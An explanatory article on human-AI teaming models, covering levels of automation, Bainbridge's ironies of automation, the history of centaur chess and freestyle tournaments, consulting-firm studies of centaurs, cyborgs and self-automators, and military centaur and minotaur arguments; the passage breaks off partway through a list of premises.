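# Human-AI teaming models and the deployment of AI agents

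## How work is divided between people and machines

Human-AI teaming is the joint work of people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the field that studies how to arrange it. A teaming model specifies which parts of a job the person does, which parts the machine does, and who has authority over whom. In the centaur model, for example, a human and an AI work as one unit, with the human directing. Other models come from engineering psychology, where researchers have argued since the 1950s over which tasks to give to machines in cockpits, control rooms and chemical plants. Software that acts on its own has reopened that argument. A person who has to carry out a program's advice may notice mistakes in it while doing so. That check is lost when the program takes dozens of steps between human decisions, so someone has to deliberately add another.

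### Chatbots and agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions, over several steps, towards a goal someone has given it. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text in response to text. The tools turn that text into actions, such as running a command on a computer, changing a database or sending a message. A chatbot, in the narrow sense, only answers a person's questions, and the person decides what to do with the answers.

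A billing migration might require a firm to make 40 separate changes to a program that holds customer data, while customers continue to pay their bills through it. Engineers can undo some of the changes by restoring the earlier code, but they cannot unsend a wrong invoice. An engineer using a chatbot describes a change, reads the suggested code, pastes it in and runs the tests. With an agent, the engineer states the goal, and the agent edits the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass.

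Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) give a more formal test in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a scheme for sorting a firm's agents by risk. They use a checklist of six properties from earlier work by Bommarito and colleagues. A system has minimal agency if it has a goal, can perceive its surroundings and can act on them. It is an agentic system if it also works in repeated cycles of perceiving and acting, adjusts to feedback, and has a defined stopping point. The agent in the billing migration has all six properties. Liu and colleagues apply the ability to act loosely, and count a question-answering tool as minimally agentic even without it. The stricter definition, which requires that ability, is better suited to questions of permission and responsibility, because those questions concern what a system is able to change.

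### Six questions about any arrangement

Six questions tell one division of work from another, whatever name it goes by:

- Who sets the goal? In the billing migration, someone decides that the program has to change and what will count as finished.
- Who plans? Someone splits the work into 40 changes and puts them in order.
- Who acts? A person or an agent edits the program and puts each change into live use.
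- Who checks? A person or a system compares the result with the goal, before customers feel the effect or afterwards.
- Who can stop the work? This takes authority and also a working means, such as a switch that cuts off the agent's access to the program.
- Who answers for the result? If a customer pays twice, someone owes an explanation and a refund.

Even when an AI agent plans, carries out and checks a task, a named person or organisation always needs to be accountable for it, because the agent cannot lose its job or pay damages.

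Military doctrine separates command from control. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) define command as the authoritative act of making decisions and ordering action, with responsibility as one of its elements. They define control as monitoring and influencing that action through direction and feedback. Under these definitions, one person can monitor a piece of work while another is responsible for it.

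*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomy into four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start new tasks without an outside trigger, and to reconfigure the collaboration itself. The first two correspond to acting and planning, and the third overlaps with setting goals. The fourth is the most far-reaching, because whoever holds it can change how the rest of the work is divided, for instance by removing a reviewer. Hasan and colleagues treat checking and approval as rules and constraints on the work, outside their measure of autonomy. They also argue that an actor's autonomy depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration. The proposal is conceptual and illustrated with a single tool for analysing software requirements, but the point about context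 is sound, since the same agent could be allowed to act freely on a test copy of a billing program but not on the live one.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate about supervision uses just three terms. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the system proceeds. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person intervenes. With the human out of the loop, nobody oversees the system in real time, although someone may read a report later. The first two differ in what happens when the person does not respond. If the engineer in charge of a billing migration goes to lunch, an agent that needs her approval waits for her, while an agent she only watches carries on with the next change.

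Liu and colleagues use these three conditions as the low, medium and high scores for autonomy, and add Feng and colleagues' finer scale of five user roles, from operator to observer. They score an agent on twelve dimensions, including supervision, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data, and a high score on any one of them puts the agent in the highest risk tier. If the firm's customer records count as regulated data, the billing migration belongs in that tier even with a person approving all 40 changes.

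The loop terms also don't specify how often the person steps in. Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist who argue for building AI around collaboration, describe the usual way of working with agents as delegation, in which the user gives an instruction, walks away and comes back later to verify. They write that in many versions of "human in the loop", the person is involved only at the start and the end. An engineer who approves the whole billing migration once is in the loop, and so is one who reads and approves each change separately, but the second is much more likely to catch a fault in the twelfth change.

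### Fitts's list

Attempts to divide work systematically between people and machines began with air traffic control. In *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951), the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors listed 11 statements about what each does better. People have the advantage in six: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. Machines have the advantage in the other five: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever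 machines do better and leave the rest to people.

The original report on the Fitts list compared people with "present-day machines" and noted that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a simple and general account of what designers do automate, and shows that the original report anticipated several objections to it. The critics reviewed in the paper make two main complaints. The first is that any task someone can describe exactly is a task for a machine, so a comparison in machine terms will always end by designing the person out. The second is that people and computers do not have fixed strengths, because a new machine changes the work and with it what people are good and bad at. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap in trying to make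 a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Researchers still divide work by listing what people and machines each do better, as Paul Fitts did in 1951. Madison and colleagues expect AI to search large datasets and explore many possible outcomes while people supply common sense and resolve ethical dilemmas. Fitts's list assigned the storage of large amounts of information to people, so at least one entry has since moved to machines. Language-model agents make the sorting harder because they can improvise a repair to a billing program as well as do repetitive editing. A correct and current list might tell a firm who would plan or act best, but skill at a task does not determine who should be able to stop it or who is accountable for it.

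### Levels of automation

A different approach came from research on remote-controlled submarines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how operators could share control of these vehicles with a computer. Their ten-level scale transfers authority gradually, rather than assigning it to either the person or the machine. At level 1 the person makes and carries out every decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves (human in the loop), and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time (human on the loop). From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting, and the person is less and less assured of being told, until at level 10 the computer acts entirely on its own.

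A single number can describe a system's level of automation only if the system is equally automated throughout, and few systems are. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A system can have a different level for each. In the billing migration, an agent might read the whole program and its error logs unaided, work out which parts depend on which, leave the engineer to choose the order of the changes, and then make each change once she approves it. Automation would then be high for the first two functions, low for deciding and middling for acting.

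In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) ran an experiment that varied which part of a dynamic control task the computer took over. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. When the computer chose among the options, operators had a lower workload and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. The effect of automation therefore depended on which function was automated, not simply on how much. Researchers disagree about how widely such findings apply. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to an article by Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the interaction between people and automation probably depends on more than information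 processing.

Even four ratings don't cover who checks the work, who can stop it, and who is responsible for the result. Suppose the firm is considering two ways to run the billing migration. Both are at level 5, because the agent makes a change only after a person approves it.

| Question | Engineer plans | Agent plans |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The head of billing | The head of billing |
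| Who plans? | An engineer lists the 40 changes and their order | The agent works out the changes and their order |
| Who acts? | The agent, after approval | The agent, after approval |
| Who checks? | A second engineer reads the code and runs her own tests | The agent runs tests that it wrote, and a manager reads its summary |
| Who can stop the work? | Either engineer, at any moment | The manager, between one change and the next |
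| Who answers for the result? | The engineer who made the plan | Nobody, until something goes wrong |

The level is the same in both columns, but the chance of catching an error can differ. If the agent misunderstands how the program rounds a tax amount, the second engineer's tests have a fair chance of exposing the error. Tests that the agent wrote may contain the same misunderstanding, and the manager would then approve a faulty change that had passed every check he was shown.

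Hasan and colleagues match their own levels of autonomy to approximate ranges on the ten-level scale. Two of these ranges include level 6, so level 6 could describe either an agent that may only carry out assigned tasks or one that may also split up the work and start new tasks.

### Bainbridge's argument

All these schemes help a designer decide which tasks to automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examined the work left to the person. Her examples came from process plants and aircraft, where designers often regarded the human operator as unreliable and tried to remove as much of the job as they could. The operator then keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

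An operator who takes over from a machine needs skills that fade without use. After months of watching the machine, even an experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the effect. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary day. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

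Monitoring is no easier. Studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring is also difficult in principle, because the firm installed the computer to decide better or faster than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is deciding well. Bainbridge concluded that dividing tasks as Fitts did was no longer sufficient, since it ignored how person and computer fit together and how the person would stay competent. The 1951 report had already raised much of this concern. As de Winter and Dodou point out, it urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines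 and take over after a breakdown, and it predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their manual skill.

In the studies Bainbridge reviewed, automation sometimes improved performance and sometimes made it worse. In one study people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator performance was better with an autopilot. In another, computer assistance made results worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's answers. An engineer who approves an agent's work can end up in the same position if they have to solve each problem again to judge the solution.

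These points apply unevenly to software. The half-hour limit applies to watching displays on which little happens, whereas a person supervising a coding agent may have too much to read. Unger and Narayanan write that many programmers who have moved from writing code to supervising agents report cognitive overload and burnout. These are self-reports, not measurements, but they suggest a different kind of strain from boredom. The argument about skill and context applies more directly. Suppose that the first 37 of the 40 billing changes go smoothly and the engineer approves each after a glance. The 38th fails halfway, leaving some customer records in the new format and some in the old. She must now work out what went wrong with a change the agent could not manage, in a program she no longer knows well.

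The engineer does have an advantage over the plant operator if she can halt the work. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap, and thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had enough time. She also suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift to keep their skills. The engineer could write several of the 40 changes in the billing migration herself, starting early enough to know the program before anything fails.

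## The centaur in chess

Bainbridge doubted that an operator could judge the decisions of a machine installed because it made better decisions than people. From 1998, chess players tried to judge the moves of chess programs, often for prize money, and most later claims about centaurs rest on their results. Every chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so it is easy to tell which side did better, but the results may not carry over to other work.

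### Advanced Chess

A chess engine is a program that searches possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player may consult an engine during the game. He hoped it would raise the level of play, remove blunders and show audiences how strong players think.

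Kasparov played the first such match in June 1998 in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and in two of the six games they could also look up past games in a database. The match ended 3–3. In this format a player typically forms a plan, uses the computer to check it for blunders, and then decides. The engine operates at levels 2 to 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, because it offers or recommends moves and the person chooses.

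Popular accounts draw stronger conclusions from these events than the evidence supports. *How To Become A Centaur* (Case, 2018) presents the León match as the world's first game of "Centaur Chess" and says that a human-AI team went on to beat the solo computer in 2005. But both players in León had a computer, so their match could not show whether a person with an engine beats an engine alone.

Experiments by the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer came closer to measuring what a person adds. In his 3-Hirn ("three brains") arrangement, two programs each proposed a move and a person chose between them. Althöfer (2000) reports that an amateur in this role could improve the play of programs much stronger than the amateur by more than a class. A class is usually a band of 200 rating points, and a player 200 points ahead of an opponent should score about 76%. The amateur supplied no moves, so the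 gain must have come from choosing well between the programs when they disagreed.

### Where the word came from

Kasparov called his format Advanced Chess, but nobody has shown that he also came up with "centaur". O'Toole (2026) found the word in a December 2001 thread on a computer chess newsgroup and reported it in *centaur / reverse centaur*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. One poster mentioned "Centaur/Advanced chess", another asked what that was, and a third explained that the mythical creature, part man and part horse, had come to stand for man and machine operating as one. The first poster's casual mention suggests that the word was already in use among computer chess players.

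The *New York Times* reported in February 2003 that ChessBase, a chess software publisher, had a "Centaur Room" on its website for people who wanted to play as a team with their computers. A trade magazine stated in 2015 that Kasparov had coined the term. The list member O'Toole was replying to wrote in August 2026 that he had not yet confirmed or refuted this. Kasparov may still be the source, since three and a half years separate the León match from the newsgroup thread. In chess, at least, "centaur" has a settled meaning of a person who plays with a computer's help and has the final say over each move.

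### The amateurs of 2005

The eight PAL/CSS Freestyle tournaments, held online between 2005 and 2008, dropped most of the restrictions. Entrants could play unaided, let an engine play for them, or combine any number of people and machines, so centaurs could now face engines playing alone.

The first tournament, in June 2005, had a top prize of $10,000. Among the favourites were two entries running Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, on 16 and 32 processors. Both went out before the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported. With four players left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) drew the tentative conclusion that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. (Grandmaster is the highest title in chess.)

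Four days later ZackS, a team of two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the final. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen had American ratings of 1685 and a little under 1400. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 points to 1.5. Some of the grandmasters in the field had ratings 1,000 points above theirs. Some people speculated that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

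Dobrov's team also used computers, so the final was between two centaurs. Over four games, the amateurs used their engines better than a grandmaster did. Hydra's early exit is better evidence against machines playing alone, though a knockout involves few games and a good deal of luck.

The amateurs' later record was respectable but not dominant. By July 2007 ZackS had played 65 rated freestyle games, scored 57.7% and ranked 33rd on the freestyle rating list. The team finished 54th out of 112 in the main stage of the sixth tournament, but Cramton reached the final of the eighth under another name.

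### What the person contributed

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary home computers and relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. At each turn they chose candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each then explored different candidates on the computer. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' scores.

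They had learned how each engine scored different kinds of position, so they had some idea which score to trust when two engines' scores differed. They also thought they could get past the horizon effect, a weakness of most engines. An engine searches only a limited number of moves ahead, and nothing beyond that point affects its score. A person can play out several moves of a promising line on the analysis board and restart the search from there, which extends the search further along that line.

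The third game of the final illustrates most of this. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of online engine games, and he had found the pawn advance on move 16 in an old correspondence game. Opening books at the time listed the position as acceptable for Black because White usually retreated a bishop instead. Dobrov played his first moves instantly, then began taking two or three minutes per move, and Stephen took this as a sign that Dobrov was no longer prepared.

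On move 23, nearly every engine rated a quiet pawn move best. The amateurs moved their queen instead, because they thought it would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They won, but that doesn't prove they were right to overrule the engines, because they played the engines' pawn move one turn later and nobody replayed the game with the moves in the other order.

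The method also sometimes failed. In very complicated positions, the two players ran out of time before the analysis gave a clear answer. In an earlier match, they chose a bishop move in such a position and were soon close to defeat. In the next game of that match, they had a promising position but argued about how to continue and lost their advantage.

A game from the sixth tournament, in June 2007, shows the horizon effect more clearly. The centaur team Flyingfatman faced Mission Control, an entry that ran the engine Rybka on 32 processors with nobody choosing the moves. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the tournaments and played in them, analysed the game. In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel (2007) writes that the centaur led the engine into a sharp opening and on move 21 played a move missing from the engine's stored openings. The engine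 kept playing quickly in a position that required long thought.

On move 24 the centaur began an attack that depended on a sacrifice six moves later. Mission Control searched about 21 half-moves deep on average, but according to Nickel it could not yet detect the sacrifice. Two moves later it took 11 minutes to reply, and it resigned almost at once. The person contributed by knowing which kind of position would keep the engine from detecting the danger for long enough.

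### Did centaurs always come first?

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) states that a centaur team consistently ranked first in the eight freestyle tournaments, even though engines were already superhuman. The list of champions largely supports this.

| Date | Champion | People and machines |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | ZackS | Two amateurs with three home computers |
| April 2006 | Zor_champ | A team running Hydra on special hardware |
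| July 2006 | Rajlich | The author of Rybka and his team |
| October 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek |
| March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, the only person in his team |
| June 2007 | Rajlich | Rybka's author and his wife, an international master |
| September 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams |
| April 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio, a correspondence player |

The second tournament is the doubtful case, because Zor_champ seems to have relied mostly on Hydra. Its final also came closest to a fair comparison between an engine with a human partner and the same engine alone. Nickel's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that Vasik Rajlich, playing with his own engine, Rybka, came second, and that Rybka playing unassisted came third. However, the two entries may not have had the same computers or the same version of the program.

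The claim weakens further when the earlier stages are included. Most of the tournaments had a large main event, from which eight or ten entries qualified for a final. Mission Control won the main event in June 2007 with 6.5 points from eight games. Nickel (2007) estimated in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half of the 112 participants had let their engines play automatically. Five of the ten qualifiers were engine-only, so centaurs qualified at roughly the same rate as engines. None of the grandmasters qualified.

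Mission Control then came sixth in the final with four points from nine games, while Rajlich won with six. Over both stages, Rajlich scored 11.5 points from 17 games and Mission Control scored 10.5. They did not face identical opponents, but a one-point lead over 17 games is weak evidence that people made the difference.

Some of the centaurs in that final hardly fit the description either. Klosterfrau, who tied for second place, chose his own moves in only two of his nine games and left the rest to the engine. Flyingfatman, who also tied for second, had played the first six rounds of the main event with no human choosing the moves.

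The rivals also had unequal hardware. In León the organisers had given both players the same computers, but freestyle entrants brought whatever they could get. The machines had the better hardware in 2005 and June 2007, which makes the centaurs' wins over Hydra and Mission Control more impressive. In April 2006 the champion had the better hardware. Rajlich's advantage was different: he had written the engine that many of his opponents were using.

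A centaur's advantage depended partly on how long it had to think. In the second tournament each side had 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. For the third, the organisers planned to return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move so that people could, in Nickel's words, "play a more constructive role".

### A simulation of the partnership

Tournament results cannot show how much of a team's success came from the person's judgement rather than from opening preparation, hardware or luck. In a study without human participants, Shoresh and Loewenstein tried to isolate one part of that judgement, the ability to tell which partner to trust in a given position.

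The team consisted of two programs, Maia and Leela. Maia was trained on human games to play the move a person would play, and the team's version had a rating of 1900, that of a strong club player. Leela learned by playing against itself, without human games. Neither program looked ahead. When they chose the same move, the team played it; otherwise, a "manager" chose between their two moves. The team played against the engine Stockfish.

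Each arrangement played 1,000 games from 500 opening positions, playing each position once with each colour. The score was wins plus half the draws, divided by the number of games. The researchers counted a result as synergy only if the team scored more than the better of its two members did alone, which is the same test as complementarity.

The researchers compared several managers. One tossed a coin. An expert manager, a newer version of Stockfish, scored both proposed moves and took the better one. A trained manager saw only the position, not the proposed moves, and had learned from the results of past games which partner to trust. The last manager, called an oracle, played out both moves against an exact copy of the opponent and chose the one that led to the better result. No real player could do that, so the oracle's results indicate how much there was to gain from perfect choices.

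In the first experiment Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

| Who chose the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Coin toss | Between the two |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.501 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Oracle | 0.799 |

A manager who knew the partners did better than one who knew more chess. Deeper search barely helped the expert. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that this is because a strong expert judges a move as if the expert would play the rest of the game, when the weaker partners will play it and may not be able to follow up. This fits with the success of the amateurs in 2005, who attributed it partly to knowing their engines well.

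The trained manager still needed some knowledge of chess. The researchers examined its network and found that it gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had taught it the rules. They found no sign that it was predicting the partners' moves. They concluded that a person with no knowledge of chess would probably fail as a centaur.

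The trained manager's choices were also hard to explain simply. An experiment from the early 1980s had found that machines were better at tactics and people were better at judging positions, especially pawn structures. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested similar features, including the number of pawn groups and the freedom of the king, but no single feature explained much of the manager's choices. A complicated combination of features produced synergy (0.47), while a simple weighted sum chose the same partner every time. A centaur in this setting therefore couldn't rely on a rule such as "trust the machine on tactics".

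In the second set of experiments, the researchers paired the same Maia with increasingly strong partners. Both the expert and the trained manager still produced synergy with the first of these, but neither did with the next two. The oracle continued to find large gains, mostly by choosing Maia's move rarely and at moments that mattered a great deal. A much weaker partner may therefore still improve the team's play, but only in a few positions, which become very hard to identify.

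The oracle's figures need some caution. Part of its advantage comes from having the opponent's replies in advance, and it might well gain something from any two players who often disagree. Testing it with two machine-like players instead of Maia and Leela would have shown how much of the gain depends on one partner being human-like.

Synergy is also a modest standard. The expert manager with the deepest search would have scored 0.942 by playing its own moves, far more than any team achieved, so anyone who wanted to win would have used it alone. Once engines were that much stronger than people, a centaur had to beat the best engine available, and the simulation does not test whether a centaur with a real person could.

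### When people stopped adding strength

A person with an engine never has to do worse than the engine alone, because they can always play its top move. The person stops contributing when overriding that move no longer improves results on average. Observers disagree about when this happened, partly because they are considering games with different time limits.

The first strong sign in games of about an hour a side is Mission Control's win in the main event of June 2007. It lost the final, which shows that people could still find weaknesses in an engine, at least when they had time to prepare for it. In July 2009 Eros Riccio won a game against a cluster of 55 computers run by the Rybka team. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others were finding it harder to see any major advantage for centaurs over engines alone. In 2017 an engine won the Ultimate Challenge, a large freestyle tournament,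 and the best centaur came third.

Kasparov said in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator could still outperform the best machines. The writer James Bridle went further in 2018, claiming that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. Kasparov's view was arguable for slow games, but Bridle's claim is closer to the story of 2005 than to any later results.

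Correspondence chess players may take days over a move, and the main international federation allows engines, so nearly every serious competitor is a centaur. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argues that the engine does not do all the work and that people and engines research openings together. ChessBase had an interest in making this claim, since the page promotes a database of correspondence games from 2018, but it agrees with what the freestyle players reported about preparation.

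The latest good evidence that humans can add to engines comes from the winner of the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, which finished in 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he sets out to show how a player could overcome the available hardware and software "just two years ago", and how very difficult it has since become to win at the highest level. That would put the last clear human contribution at around 2020. However, his opponents were also centaurs, so his wins show that some people used engines better than others, not that a person improves on the best engine left to run for the same number of days.

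The most likely dates are therefore between 2007 and 2017 for games of about an hour, and around 2020 for correspondence play. Having the same engine on the same computer play a long series of games with and without a person would settle the question, but nobody seems to have run this experiment.

Draws make even that experiment harder to interpret. ChessBase reported that 55% of games in the main event of the eighth freestyle tournament, in April 2008, were drawn, up from about 50% in earlier events with the same time limit. It suggested that more powerful hardware and software might be the reason. If both sides make almost no mistakes, nearly every game is a draw, so a person who still understood something the engine did not would have few chances to use that knowledge to win.

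## What people mean by centaur, cyborg, reverse centaur and minotaur

The word "centaur" has spread from chess to office work, weapons and machine learning, and its meaning has changed. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up two disputes. One is about whether the person and the machine take separate parts of a job or work on every part together. The other is about who directs whom.

Writers contrast "centaur" with different terms depending on what they are comparing. Researchers who study how closely people and AI mix their work contrast it with "cyborg", a way of working in which human and AI contributions are so mixed that no clear division of tasks remains. Writers concerned with who is in charge contrast it with arrangements in which the machine leads. In a reverse centaur, the machine sets the task or the pace and the person serves it. A minotaur is a team of humans directed by an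 AI. An engineer who writes a billing program in constant exchange with an AI, and decides what to keep, is therefore a cyborg under the first distinction and a centaur under the second.

### Centaurs and cyborgs at a consulting firm

The use of "centaur" and "cyborg" for office work comes from research at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) saw two patterns among consultants who used AI successfully. Centaurs gave some tasks to the AI and kept others for themselves. Cyborgs used the AI in everything they did and went back and forth with it continually. Both kinds of consultant were in charge of their own work, so they differed only in how closely they interleaved it with the AI's.

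A team that included some of the same researchers later found a third group, which also raises the question of direction. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 244 BCG consultants and nearly 5,000 recorded exchanges with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, each consultant read fictitious interview notes and business data about a company with three brands, then wrote a memo telling its chief executive which brand to invest in. The researchers scored the memos on whether they named the correct brand and how persuasive they were. The consultants could choose whether and how to use the AI.

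| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who chose what to do | The consultant | The consultant | The AI |
| Who chose how to do it | The AI, to a large extent | The consultant | The AI |
| Accuracy | Below the centaurs | Highest | Below the centaurs |
| Persuasiveness | High | High | Lower |
| What they learned | How to work with AI | More about the subject | Neither |

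(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

One centaur asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then applied the formula in a spreadsheet. Cyborgs gave the AI a persona, broke the problem into modules, pointed out contradictions and argued with its answers. Self-automators pasted all the data into one or two prompts. According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of self-automators accepted the output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

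Candelon and colleagues attribute the centaurs' accuracy to their control over the analysis, which protected them from AI recommendations that sounded confident but were sometimes wrong. Cyborgs checked the AI's work, but some did so by asking the AI to check itself, and its replies occasionally persuaded them to accept a wrong answer.

Only about 34 people worked as centaurs, and they chose to work that way. Consultants who already knew how to do the analysis may have needed the AI least, in which case their accuracy came from their knowledge rather than how they used the AI. The result also depends on the AI being wrong fairly often. With a newer model that usually picked the right brand, self-automators might be as accurate as anyone.

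The findings on skill also call for caution. Candelon and colleagues write that cyborgs maintained their knowledge of the subject, and Walsh writes that they gained little. Both can be true, but writing one memo gives people little time to gain or lose expertise. The findings are better evidence of what each group practised than of what its members would be able to do a year later.

Self-automators may make up more than 27% of office workers in general, because the people in this study were motivated and knew that researchers were watching. An employer that only counts how often its staff accept the AI's output can't tell a self-automator who accepts the first draft from a cyborg who accepts a text after an hour of arguing with the AI.

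The two questions in the table, who chooses what to do and who chooses how, allow for a fourth group, in which the AI picks the task and the person decides how to do it, but no consultant worked that way. Candelon and colleagues conclude that professionals who give up control over what to work on tend to give up control over how to do it too. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 only answered questions and had no means of assigning work to anyone. People mostly take tasks from a machine because an employer or an army has arranged it, and in this experiment the consultants made their own arrangements.

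### A centaur with nobody present

In machine learning, Saghafian and Idan (2024) use "centaur" in a much narrower sense, for a model that has human intuition built into the way it learns. *Effective Generative AI* compares a centaur to a merger of two businesses, and ordinary human-in-the-loop methods to a partnership, in which the businesses remain separate and may ignore each other.

Their definition has three conditions. At least one of the datasets has to record human judgement, such as preferences, opinions or decisions, which are subjective and may be wrong. That record has to change the model's internal settings directly. And something has to limit how much influence it has, depending on how expert the people are and how good their feedback is. In the general form, the developers train one model on ordinary data, with settings θ_M, and another on human judgements, with settings θ_H.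 They then look for the settings γ of a combined model that

minimise E[ℓ(z; γ, θ_M, θ_H)], subject to C(γ, θ_M) ≤ c₁ and C(γ, θ_H) ≤ c₂.

Here ℓ is the combined model's error on a case z, E is the average over all cases, and the two constraints limit how much the result can depend on either source.

Saghafian's laboratory and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built such a model for transplant patients at risk of returning to hospital. In one version of the method, developers train a model to predict what experts would say about a patient, then give that prediction to the main model as an additional input. Saghafian and Idan report that the combined model did best, followed by the algorithm alone, with the human experts last by a clear margin. Experts who did worse than the algorithm could therefore still improve it. The physicians were also more willing to take advice from the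 combined model than from the algorithm alone.

Saghafian and Idan regard many language models as moving towards this kind of centaur, because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. By that standard, an agent that ran a whole billing migration overnight with nobody watching could count as a centaur. The definition describes how a model came to be and leaves open who sets the goal, who checks and who can stop the work. Saghafian and Idan also treat the two sides as equals in learning, while most other authors put the human in charge. For questions of authority, their definition is best kept apart from the rest. (Centaur is also the name of an unrelated AI model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments.)

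### Centaur warfighting

The dispute about direction is sharpest in military writing. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, introduced the idea of "centaur warfighting" in 2016. He argued that there is no need to choose between humans and automation. In his view, machines react faster and strike more precisely, while people cope better with unexpected situations and moral dilemmas, so a team of both should usually beat either alone. *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes him as writing that the best systems will be "hybrid cognitive architectures that leverage the advantages of each".

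Scharre's model case is a gun that the US military has used since 2010 to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Radar and a computer aim the gun, and they could find and destroy targets unaided, but military rules require an operator to authorise each engagement, mainly to avoid hitting friendly aircraft or troops. Commanders decide what the gun defends, the computer plans and aims, and the operator checks and can refuse to fire, which puts a human in the loop. Scharre also accepts arrangements with a human on the loop, and expects them to become more common as fighting speeds up.

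### The argument for minotaurs

Two philosophers, Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, think that the human will often lose the leading role. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict that many future units will consist of people whom an AI directs. Their argument has six main premises:

1. AI is better at the mental work of war than robots are at the physical work. Software can combine drone, satellite and camera data to identify targets in near real time. Emplacing heavy ammunition, clearing a building or crossing mud and snow still takes people.
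2. Civilian employers facing the same imbalance already let machines direct people. Amazon's warehouse software stores goods wherever that will save time later, so workers cannot find a product until a handheld device tells them where it is.
3. Faster fighting leaves people less time to decide, and armies will have to hand more decisions to computers.
4. People tend to defer to a machine that has proved reliable, which psychologists call automation bias. Soldiers will seldom contradict a system that sees more of the battlefield than they do, and its advice will come to have the force of an order.
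5. Commanders must not expose their troops to unnecessary risk, including fire from their own side. If direction by an AI reduces that risk, they have a moral reason to adopt it.
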